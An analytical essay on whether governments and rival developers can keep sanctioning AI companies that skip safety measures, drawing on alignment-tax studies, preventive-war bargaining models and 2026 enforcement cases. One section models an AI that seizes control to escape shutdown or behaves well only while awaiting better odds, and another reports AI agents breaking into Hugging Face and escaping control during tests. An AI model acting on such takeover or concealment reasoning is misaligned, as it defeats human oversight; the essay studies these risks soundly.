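This matters for sanctions only if defectors gain on enforcers. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives one reason to doubt that they will. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. The name comes from a proof about certain games, in which the first player can use any winning strategy the second player might have.

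If a careless developer got rich by building data centres or selling AI services, for example, a careful one could do the same, so the two would grow at the same rate and *R* would stay constant. Christiano accepts that unaligned AI might gain a one-time advantage if it cared more about the distant future than people do. In the closing-time formula, this raises *R*₀ but doesn't change *γ*. It brings the closing date forward if the defector is already gaining on the enforcers, but it can't make the defector start gaining.

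Wei Dai, replying to Christiano's post, doubted that people could always copy the winning strategy. An AI that defers to its users has to respect their mistakes, and some strategies may be too complex for people to understand. Dai also thought the assumption was better described as a goal for researchers. Christiano answered that an AI could serve its users' short-term wishes and still gather resources for them, because one of those wishes might be to gain influence they could use later. But he added that the assumption could also fail because people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI when it seemed like a good idea.

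A company that follows a safety rule can copy everything a defecting developer does except break the rule, so the defector's advantage depends heavily on the size of the alignment tax.

#### Measured estimates of the alignment tax

AI researchers usually measure the tax by testing the same model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a similar definition for reasoning ability and counts the tax as zero if performance stays the same or improves.

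How much capability developers give up for safety varies a lot with the training method. In *Safety Tax* (2025), safety training with a dataset called SafeChain reduced the average accuracy of a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on reasoning tests by about 7 percent. Training with another dataset, DirectRefusal, was better at preventing harmful answers but reduced accuracy by about 31 percent.

Much of that loss seems avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it largely to training examples that differ greatly from what the model normally writes. Adapting the DirectRefusal examples to the model's own style raised average reasoning accuracy by about 30 percent compared with training on the original examples. As few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively.

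It also matters what kind of usefulness a model loses through safety training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about different cultures and found that safety training made them refuse more often, but no less accurate when they did answer. The loss was not clearly larger or smaller in larger models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

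These studies measure differences in ability at one moment, but the closing time depends mainly on differences in growth. Suppose a 31 percent loss of accuracy meant an equal loss of strength for the enforcers and happened only once. *R*₀ would rise from 0.1 to 0.145, and with a growth gap of 0.2 the window would close after 9.7 years instead of 11.5. If careful developers instead lost 31 percent of their growth factor with every generation of models, the tax alone would create a growth gap, and *R* would rise from 0.1 to 1 in about six generations. With a 7 percent loss per generation, the same rise would take about 31 generations.

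The studies also leave out slower measures such as long test periods. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to implement and do little harm to capabilities. If so, the techniques in common use will tend to have a low tax, and developers will mostly be tempted to defect on high-tax techniques they haven't yet adopted.

#### Delays and AI-assisted research

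When progress is fast, even a short delay can leave a developer well behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Suppose a developer's capability doubles every four months and it spends three months testing each model. A defector that is otherwise equal but skips the tests would be about 1.7 times as capable. If both kept improving at the same rate, that ratio would stay the same, so the defector would have a one-time advantage, much as in Christiano's argument.

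The lead would keep growing if better models helped a developer improve the next ones. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this feedback has begun. METR estimates that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

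The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, still take the finding seriously enough to forecast that AIs better at research than the best human teams will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

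Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling its pace requires finding better methods roughly two to three times as fast. Experiments also need computing power. In a simple model where computing power matters as much as labour, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

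A developer that used its newest models for research without testing them first would get their help sooner than a careful rival. Its lead could then let it grow faster than the rival, so a rule that delays the internal use of new models may put developers who comply at a much greater disadvantage than one that only delays release. However, the leader runs into the harder problems first, while those behind may be able to copy its solutions to the easier ones.

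Evidence also suggests that gains on tests overstate gains in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Both companies' internal systems may still be speeding up research, but a defector's lead on tests may give it less practical advantage than it seems to.

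#### Developers with safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and all three publish policies on how they will manage serious risks, so at least on paper they don't look like defectors. Anthropic's revenue is also growing faster than that of the other company Todd compares. If the alignment tax were large and these companies were bearing it, less constrained rivals would probably be overtaking them.

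However, a published policy doesn't show how much a company gives up to follow it. The leaders have more money, researchers and computing power than most of their rivals, and these advantages could keep them ahead even if their safety policies slowed them substantially. A better test would compare the share of computing power that developers use for safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion.

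There is therefore little evidence that careless developers currently outgrow careful ones, although we can't rule out an advantage for a developer that skips expensive safety measures. Such a difference in growth matters most if the enforcers are rival developers. A government's resources usually grow by only a few percent a year, much more slowly than the revenue of frontier AI companies. Todd estimates that these companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. At the latter rate, a company with a thousandth of a government's revenue would match it in a little over three years. Growth would almost certainly slow before then, but the company could still become much harder for the government to sanction, even if skipping safety measures had contributed nothing to its growth.

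## Acting early against a rising power

An enforcer that expects to lose its ability to sanction a defector has a reason to act early, even if the defector has done little harm so far. The defector can promise to behave well later, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise once it is too strong to punish. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades because it may explain preventive wars, in which states attack rivals that are growing stronger. Their models are about states and armies, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

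### The commitment problem

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon argued in 1995 that states may fight anyway because a state that will be stronger later can't bind itself to keep to such a division. This is called a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one condition covers several versions of it.

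Suppose a rising state and a declining state share an income of 1 unit a year. Either can start a war. The winner takes all the income from then on, but fighting permanently destroys a fraction *d* of it. Each year's income is worth *δ* times as much as the previous year's, so all present and future income is worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*). If the rising state would win with probability *p*, a war is worth *p*(1 − *d*)*B* to it and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*B* to the declining state.

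To prevent a war, the rising state can offer all of this year's income. But from next year its chance of winning will be higher, at *p*′, and it will then refuse any division that gives it less than a war would. The declining state therefore fights now if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*B* > 1 + *δ*[*B* − *p*′(1 − *d*)*B*]

The left side is what it expects to get from fighting now. The right side is the most it can get today plus the most it can keep after the shift in power.

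For example, let *δ* be 0.95, so that *B* is 20, and let war destroy 20 percent of the income. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 30 to 70 percent, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × (20 − 11.2), or about 9.4, so the declining state fights. Both states would prefer a permanent 60–40 split, which would give the declining state 12 and the rising state 8, compared with 11.2 and 4.8 from war. But a year later the rising state could get 11.2 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 40 percent. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 50 percent, waiting would be worth up to 12.4 to the declining state, and there would be no reason for war.

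When both states are very patient, the declining state fights if the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points when war destroys 20 percent. If war destroys half of everything or more, no shift in power is large enough to make the declining state fight.

The same logic applies whenever someone can accept a loss to lock in a share of future benefits. Powell's examples include coups and laws that shield a policy from later governments. A government that breaks up an AI company similarly gives up some of the economic benefits the company would have brought, so that it can keep control. It has the strongest reason to do this when the company is about to gain a lot of power quickly and a breakup would do little economic damage.

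Better information doesn't necessarily make conflict less likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in the 1930s as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. A government that learned a developer would soon be beyond its control might likewise act sooner than it otherwise would have.

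### Slow shifts and the cost of waiting

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) shows that slow shifts in power, like sudden ones, can cause war if they last long enough, because a patient state cares about what it stands to lose in ten years as well as next year. Powell's condition makes only sudden shifts look dangerous because it compares one year with the next.

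Suppose the rising state's chance of winning increases by 4 percentage points a year for ten years, from 30 to 70 percent, and war still destroys 20 percent of the income. Each year's increase is far below the 25-point threshold. But if the states discount the future by only 1 percent a year, fighting now would give the declining state, on average, 56 percent of the value of all income. In ten years the rising state will be able to claim 56 percent of all income from then on, which is worth 51 percent of the total today. The two claims add up to 107 percent, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. At a discount of 5 percent a year, the later claim is worth only 34 percent today, and peace is possible.

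A modest growth gap could therefore make patient enforcers act early. Elected governments may not be that patient, since most of the benefit would go to their successors.

Waiting can also be expensive. Powell describes a state that can deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending heavily on arms. Suppose it holds 70 percent of total income and spends 20 points of that on deterrence, leaving 50. If it has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 20 percent of total income, and would need no arms afterwards, fighting gives it an expected 56. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States never launched that war, which suggests that leaders can feel this pressure for a long time without acting on it.

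Enforcers who have to inspect AI developers for decades face a milder version of the choice, between continuing the inspections and taking a drastic measure that would make them unnecessary. The less inspections cost, the weaker the case for the drastic measure.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

In these examples, power shifts regardless of what the declining side does. But enforcers can also strengthen a defector by tolerating its violations. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models a similar problem, in which two states bargain over territory and holding more of it improves a state's chance of winning a later war. In each round, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or fights.

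Fearon shows that as long as small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength, the second state never fights, even though giving in to the first demand will lead to more. In each round, the first state demands just enough to leave the second indifferent between fighting and giving in. The economist Thomas Schelling called this approach salami tactics.

How far the first state expands depends on how much territory affects the chance of winning a war. Suppose the contest formula from earlier gives that chance, with each state's territory as its strength. Suppose also that *δ* is 0.9, the first state starts with 60 percent of the territory, and the second state's losses from war would equal a tenth of the value of owning all the territory forever. If strength is decisive (*m* = 2), the first state takes just over 1 percentage point in the first round but owns everything after 15 rounds.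 If strength matters less (*m* = 0.5), its share levels off at about 71 percent.

It is rational for the second state not to fight, because a war over 1 percent of the territory would be as destructive as a war over all of it, and each round of peace lets the state benefit from what it still holds. A developer could exploit the same reasoning by shortening its safety tests slightly with each new model, if each shortcut earned it a little more money for resisting regulators. However, a regulator usually deals with several companies and may punish a small violation to warn the others. A model of conflict between only two states leaves this out.

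War becomes possible when a single concession would cause a large jump in power. If a mountain pass gives whoever holds it a large military advantage, the state that holds it may accept every demand up to the pass and then fight to keep it. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause war between patient states, because the one-time cost of fighting is negligible compared with an endless stream of future benefits. Powell assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of all future income, which seems more realistic, and finds that the jump then has to be fairly large to cause war. With AI, the equivalent of the pass might be a model that could do most AI research by itself. A government that had tolerated many smaller steps might suddenly act to prevent that one, and the developer might not expect it.

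### Giving up power in advance

A rising state could avoid war by agreeing to become less powerful. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models states that can negotiate over weapons and other sources of power as well as over territory. In the basic version of the model, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. In the earlier numerical example, the rising state could scrap enough weapons to keep its future chance of winning at 50 percent instead of rising to 70. The declining state would then have no reason to fight, and the rising state could keep up to 8.8 units instead of the 4.8 it would expect from war.

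States have agreed to limit their military power. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five countries, including the fast-growing American one, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, France kept its fleet at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

For AI, the closest equivalent is probably a limit on computing power. Researchers can't unlearn a better training method, but Chadefaux argues that intangible sources of power matter mostly when combined with material ones. If that holds for AI, a developer with excellent methods and few chips would be less of a threat. It may not hold if methods improve so much that a few chips are enough.

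Chadefaux also describes cases where bargaining over power fails. Some kinds of power come in units too large to divide, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. Others are also sources of wealth, so China, for instance, might not be willing to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. AI chips are similar, because the same data centre can serve paying customers and train a more powerful model. Bargaining over such resources can break down if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side. The rising side would then have to give up a lot now for later benefits it hardly values. A company whose investors expect rapid growth this year might face this choice.

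### Power shifts that others can't see

States often choose to become more powerful, for example by starting a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that peace follows if rivals can observe this choice, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the programme. If the programme might go unnoticed, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the United States had suspected.

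Suppose an attacker would lose 10 units by attacking and 50 if a target's hidden programme succeeded. Attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the programme exists is above 20 percent. At that threshold, four out of five targets would be innocent. If the attacker would lose only 5 units by attacking, the threshold would be 10 percent and nine out of ten targets would be innocent. Reducing the attacker's losses from attacking can therefore lead to more mistaken attacks unless the evidence also improves.

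AI developers are hard to observe because outsiders may not see the models they use internally. A developer that follows the rules therefore has its own reason to welcome inspections, which may be the only way to show that it isn't hiding anything.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect that if one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that fear of sabotage would discourage states from racing ahead, and that governments should try to keep the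 standoff stable.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the policy institute RAND, calls the idea useful but objects that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

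The objection about visibility seems strongest for research methods and finished models, and weaker for large training runs, which depend on a few big data centres that Barnett thinks inspectors could count. This concentration also slightly weakens the objection about targets, because an attacker might gain time by disrupting only the biggest sites. But a state that expected sabotage would have good reason to spread out and protect its computing power, and the delay might then be short.

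The lack of a clear threshold matters less if states are cautious. A government that doesn't know when its rivals would attack might stay well short of anything that could provoke them. But it might misjudge how much they will tolerate, or they might attack it for something it hadn't done.

Escalation is the most serious problem with acting early. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they say either might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is clearly improving itself at an accelerating rate.

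Powell's condition gives a rough way to compare these risks. It implies that a nuclear war that destroyed more than half of everything would never be worth starting. If sabotage has a 10 percent chance of leading to a war that destroys everything, and otherwise destroys 5 percent, the expected loss is 14.5 percent. For very patient states, sabotage is then worthwhile if it prevents the rival's chance of winning from rising by more than 17 percentage points. This probably makes sabotage look too attractive, because the formula assumes that a single act settles the conflict for good, while a rival that could rebuild its data centres in two years would only be delayed by that long.

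It is also unclear whether AI would shift power that much. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon, who argues in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack, so it would have much less reason to start a preventive war.

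#### What leaders believe

States act on the shift in power they expect, which may differ from the one that would happen. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. Researchers disagree widely about how high that risk is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and the RAND researchers at the low end.

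Rendall and colleagues suggest that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leaves them less prepared for AI that escapes human control. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become could help leaders prepare for it, but could also make them more willing to attack.

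#### Racing instead of punishing

A country that fears falling behind can also try to catch up by skipping safety measures itself. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a race carries three risks: a rival could win it, it could cause a war, or everyone could lose control of AI. They quote Hendrycks and colleagues, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

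Racing would narrow the growth gap, but it would also make the enforcer a second defector, and it might prompt a rival that wasn't racing to start. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but think it might feel forced to if American leaders kept talking and acting as if it were. They also warn that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely, since a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

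*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In terms of Powell's model, a country that could withstand a rival's lead would lose less when power shifted, so it would have less reason to attack early.

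### Promises of restraint by a leader

The leading country could also try to convince its rivals that it won't use its lead to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call this approach "restraint" and discuss how the United States might demonstrate it. They distinguish between costly signals, which either reveal a country's intentions or give it something to lose by breaking its word, and foreclosure guarantees, which make it difficult or impossible for the country to threaten rivals later.

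A public promise is a simple costly signal, because a government that breaks it may lose its reputation and its voters' support. But a country with a decisive advantage over everyone else might gain so much by exploiting it that its reputation would no longer matter. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Voters might not object if the promise was made to a foreign adversary and they benefited from the government breaking it.

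They also describe a type shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. A government may make a promise sincerely, but its successor may not feel bound by it, and overwhelming power could change the aims of the people who made the promise. Foreclosure guarantees avoid both problems if they work, for much the same reason that scrapping weapons does in Chadefaux's model. Patell and Guest's options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, and using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities.

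Restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival government sees a 30 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. Multiplied together, these give a 6 percent chance of disaster. If American promises lowered the chance of such a threat to 20 percent, the total would fall to 3 percent. That might be enough to keep the rival from launching an attack that carried a serious risk of nuclear war, even though it still didn't fully trust the United States.

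Rivals may also hold a government responsible for what its companies do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, which developed the Go-playing program AlphaGo, with American state power. Rivals might therefore doubt that the United States was holding back if its companies appeared to be racing.

Restraint also can't remove the fear of an accident. If a careless developer lost control of its AI, other countries could suffer even if the developer's government meant well. They would want evidence that the developer was following safety rules, which a promise not to attack them would not provide.

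### When the rising party is an AI system

The defector that becomes harder to punish could be an AI system. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns 1 unit of reward for every step it keeps running. At each step, humans shut it down with probability *p*. The AI can instead give up *C* units of reward once to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. It values each step *γ* times as much as the one before.

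Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) to the AI, and seizing control is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*, where *γ* is the AI's discount factor, *p* is the chance that humans shut it down at each step, and *C* is what it loses by seizing control. If *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1 percent, cooperating is worth about 50 units and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI does better by seizing control if *C* is less than about 49. If *γ* is 0.9 and *p* is 10 percent, *C* must be less than about 3.7. An AI with a *γ* of 0.5 wouldn't seize control even if *C* were zero and *p* were 50 percent. The model therefore applies mainly to AI systems that care about the distant future, and most current ones may not.

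Threatening such an AI with shutdown can backfire. If *γ* is 0.99, raising the chance of shutdown, *p*, from 1 to 5 percent increases the most it would give up to seize control from 49 to 82 units, and lowering *p* to 0.1 percent reduces it to 8. This is because the chance of shutdown is the same however the AI behaves, so it can't make itself safer by cooperating. A threat that applied only to misbehaving systems would give it a reason to behave well, if humans could tell which systems were misbehaving.

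Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because humans expect an attack and shut the AI down first. If it would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation form an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. But conflict can also be an equilibrium, because humans who expect an attack do better to shut the AI down, and an AI that expects a shutdown may do better to fight. Both sides can end up in a conflict neither wanted, which Rendall and colleagues also consider possible.

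Early attacks are more likely when there is an advantage to moving first. Powell shows that if both sides are patient, and attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, no peaceful division is stable unless conflict would destroy at least a sixth of what they are fighting over. Each side knows that waiting gives the other the chance to attack first.

Saklakov assumes that an AI that tries to seize control always succeeds, so it never gains by waiting. Suppose instead that the attempt can fail, and that humans then shut the AI down. With *γ* at 0.99, *p* at 1 percent and no other loss from failing, the AI would need a better than 51 percent chance of success to gain by trying. An AI with a 30 percent chance would cooperate for now, but if it expected that chance to rise to 80 percent, it might only be waiting for better odds. Humans would then be in the position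 of Powell's declining state, and they could infer little about what the AI would do later from its good behavior so far. They might try to check its incentives directly, but Saklakov argues that for a complex system the necessary calculations could be too difficult.

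## When punishing an AI company hurts the enforcer

When hospitals, pension funds and armed forces depend on a company, sanctioning it can harm the public more as the company grows, even if the fine and the legal work stay the same.

A sanction can hurt the enforcer through collateral damage, for example when customers lose a service they need. The company can also use its money and connections to change the rules or make trouble for the officials who enforce them. If the company is foreign, its home government may retaliate. Whether a government is right to hold back depends on its reason. It may be right to spare a company because its collapse would hurt millions of people, but not because it donates to political campaigns.

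### Collateral damage

Suppose that suspending a product costs a company $10 million a day in revenue, and that customers value the product at $20 million a day more than they pay for it. If they have no alternative, they lose $2 for every $1 the company loses, a fee-to-fine ratio of 2:1. That is worse than the 1:1 ratio of the weak punishers in the experiments by Bone and colleagues. If 90 percent of customers can switch at once to an equally good product, the ratio improves to 1:5. In this example, being hard to replace protects a company, and its size doesn't matter.

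A fine does less collateral damage than a suspension because the money goes to the government. But pension funds may own shares in the company, and the government may later collect less tax from it.

#### The precedent of large banks

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it, and that it had moved money for clients in countries under US sanctions. It paid about $1.9 billion. The US Justice Department filed criminal charges but agreed to drop them after five years if the bank reformed. HSBC made about $20.6 billion before tax that year, so the payment equaled about five weeks of profit.

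HSBC could have lost its licence to operate in the United States if it had been convicted. In 2016 the Republican staff of a House of Representatives committee reported that the Justice Department's leaders, fearing for the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank without a deal to defer prosecution. Officials in Britain, the bank's home country, had also intervened, and the finance minister, George Osborne, had written to the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

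Three months after the settlement, Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some institutions had become so large that they were hard to prosecute, because charges could harm the national or even the world economy. Holder later insisted that no bank was too big to jail. In 2014 two other large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion. Both kept their US licences, and no financial crisis followed. Prosecutors could apparently punish large banks more severely than they had thought, as long as a conviction didn't automatically close the bank.

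In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett found that in US federal cases, deals like HSBC's went mostly to large public companies, while most convicted companies were small. This suggests but doesn't prove that prosecutors are more lenient with companies because they are large, since large companies can also offer more cooperation and more thorough reforms. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. But prosecutors may have charged only the companies they expected to survive.

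An AI company's failure would probably do less damage than a large bank's. Banks owe each other money, so one failure can bring down others within days. If an AI company failed, another company could buy its models and keep them running. The bigger danger may be that a government assumes, without checking, that the damage would be severe, as the Justice Department seems to have done in 2012.

#### What figures on size can show

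An AI company's valuation reflects the profits investors expect, which may come partly from beating rivals. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a sanction sent half of OpenAI's customers to Google, OpenAI's investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars while the customers lost very little.

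Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can absorb a fine. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so it could pay a billion-dollar fine with about a day's revenue. Revenue also shows that customers value a product at least as much as they pay for it, but not how much they would lose by switching to another one.

AI's share of economic growth is the figure most likely to worry a government. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. The figure also covers a whole sector, and punishing one developer would not stop its rivals from building data centres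 unless investors expected more punishments to follow.

Politicians may still care more about the stock market than about these distinctions. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that investment in data centres has raised share prices, which has led richer Americans to spend more. President Trump said that AI executives had agreed to win over communities near data centres by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs, and suggested that the centres might move overseas if people kept opposing them. A local government whose schools receive money from a developer also has a reason to oppose sanctions on that developer.

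The armed forces could also become dependent on AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These contracts are small for such companies, but the department could still struggle without a model once its staff had built their work around it. Having four suppliers reduces that risk.

### Two sanctions in 2026

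On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, citing national security. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

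A government that can take a leading company's best products off the market can still punish that company. The collateral damage was probably modest, since customers could still use Anthropic's older models or its rivals' models. It might have been much greater if the order had covered every Anthropic model or lasted a year.

The episode is weaker evidence of whether governments will punish careless developers, since the department acted on security grounds, not because Anthropic had broken a safety rule. Anthropic also had few allies in the administration, and Basu describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. If enforcement depends on a president's discretion, sanctions may fall on the company with the worst political connections rather than the worst safety record. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who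 consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely.

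The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would total $400,000. If it counted one per defendant for each misled user instead, the penalty would reach $1 billion at 200,000 users.

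The other remedies may matter more. California wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders requiring the company to change how it tests models. Such orders could slow OpenAI down. In the race model by Han and colleagues, when the prize was large and close, slowing a developer deterred it much better than fining its current income.

OpenAI can still resist. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but the company knows far more about its incidents than the state does, and California could spend years trying to get the evidence.

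California also has something to lose by punishing OpenAI. When Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company, the concessions he announced included a promise that it would stay in California. The state evidently valued the company's presence, yet it sued OpenAI about a year later. The risk of collateral damage can therefore make an enforcer cautious without stopping it.

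### Influence over the rules

Growth can make political influence a better investment. Suppose a new rule would reduce the value of a $1.4 trillion company by 1 percent, or $14 billion. Spending $100 million to fight the rule would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the rule passing by just over 0.7 percentage points. For a $14 billion company facing the same 1 percent loss, that spending would have to lower the chance by more than 71 percentage points.

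AI companies and their investors have started to spend on this scale. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying expenses for 2024. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other backers launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Spending figures don't show how many votes the money changed, or whether a law would have failed anyway.

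Several of these political fights concern the states, which have passed most American AI safety laws. Ramzanali and Lenhart list laws in California and New York that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and an Illinois law that will soon require independent audits. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

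In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout writes that AI companies have sought a federal moratorium on state enforcement, a separate federal agency to license large models, and immunity from antitrust law. Teachout prefers many independent enforcers, including state attorneys general and private citizens who can sue, so that a company that captures the federal government can't escape punishment altogether. Independent enforcers would also help with the problem in the earlier coalition calculation, where one government's departure could end the sanctions. A state attorney general can sue without waiting for anyone else.

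If a company persuades a governor to drop a case, the next governor can bring a similar one, but if Congress overrides state laws and takes away the state's authority, nobody in the state can bring such a case until Congress changes the law again.

#### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. It calls for internal controls, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, an external auditor, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

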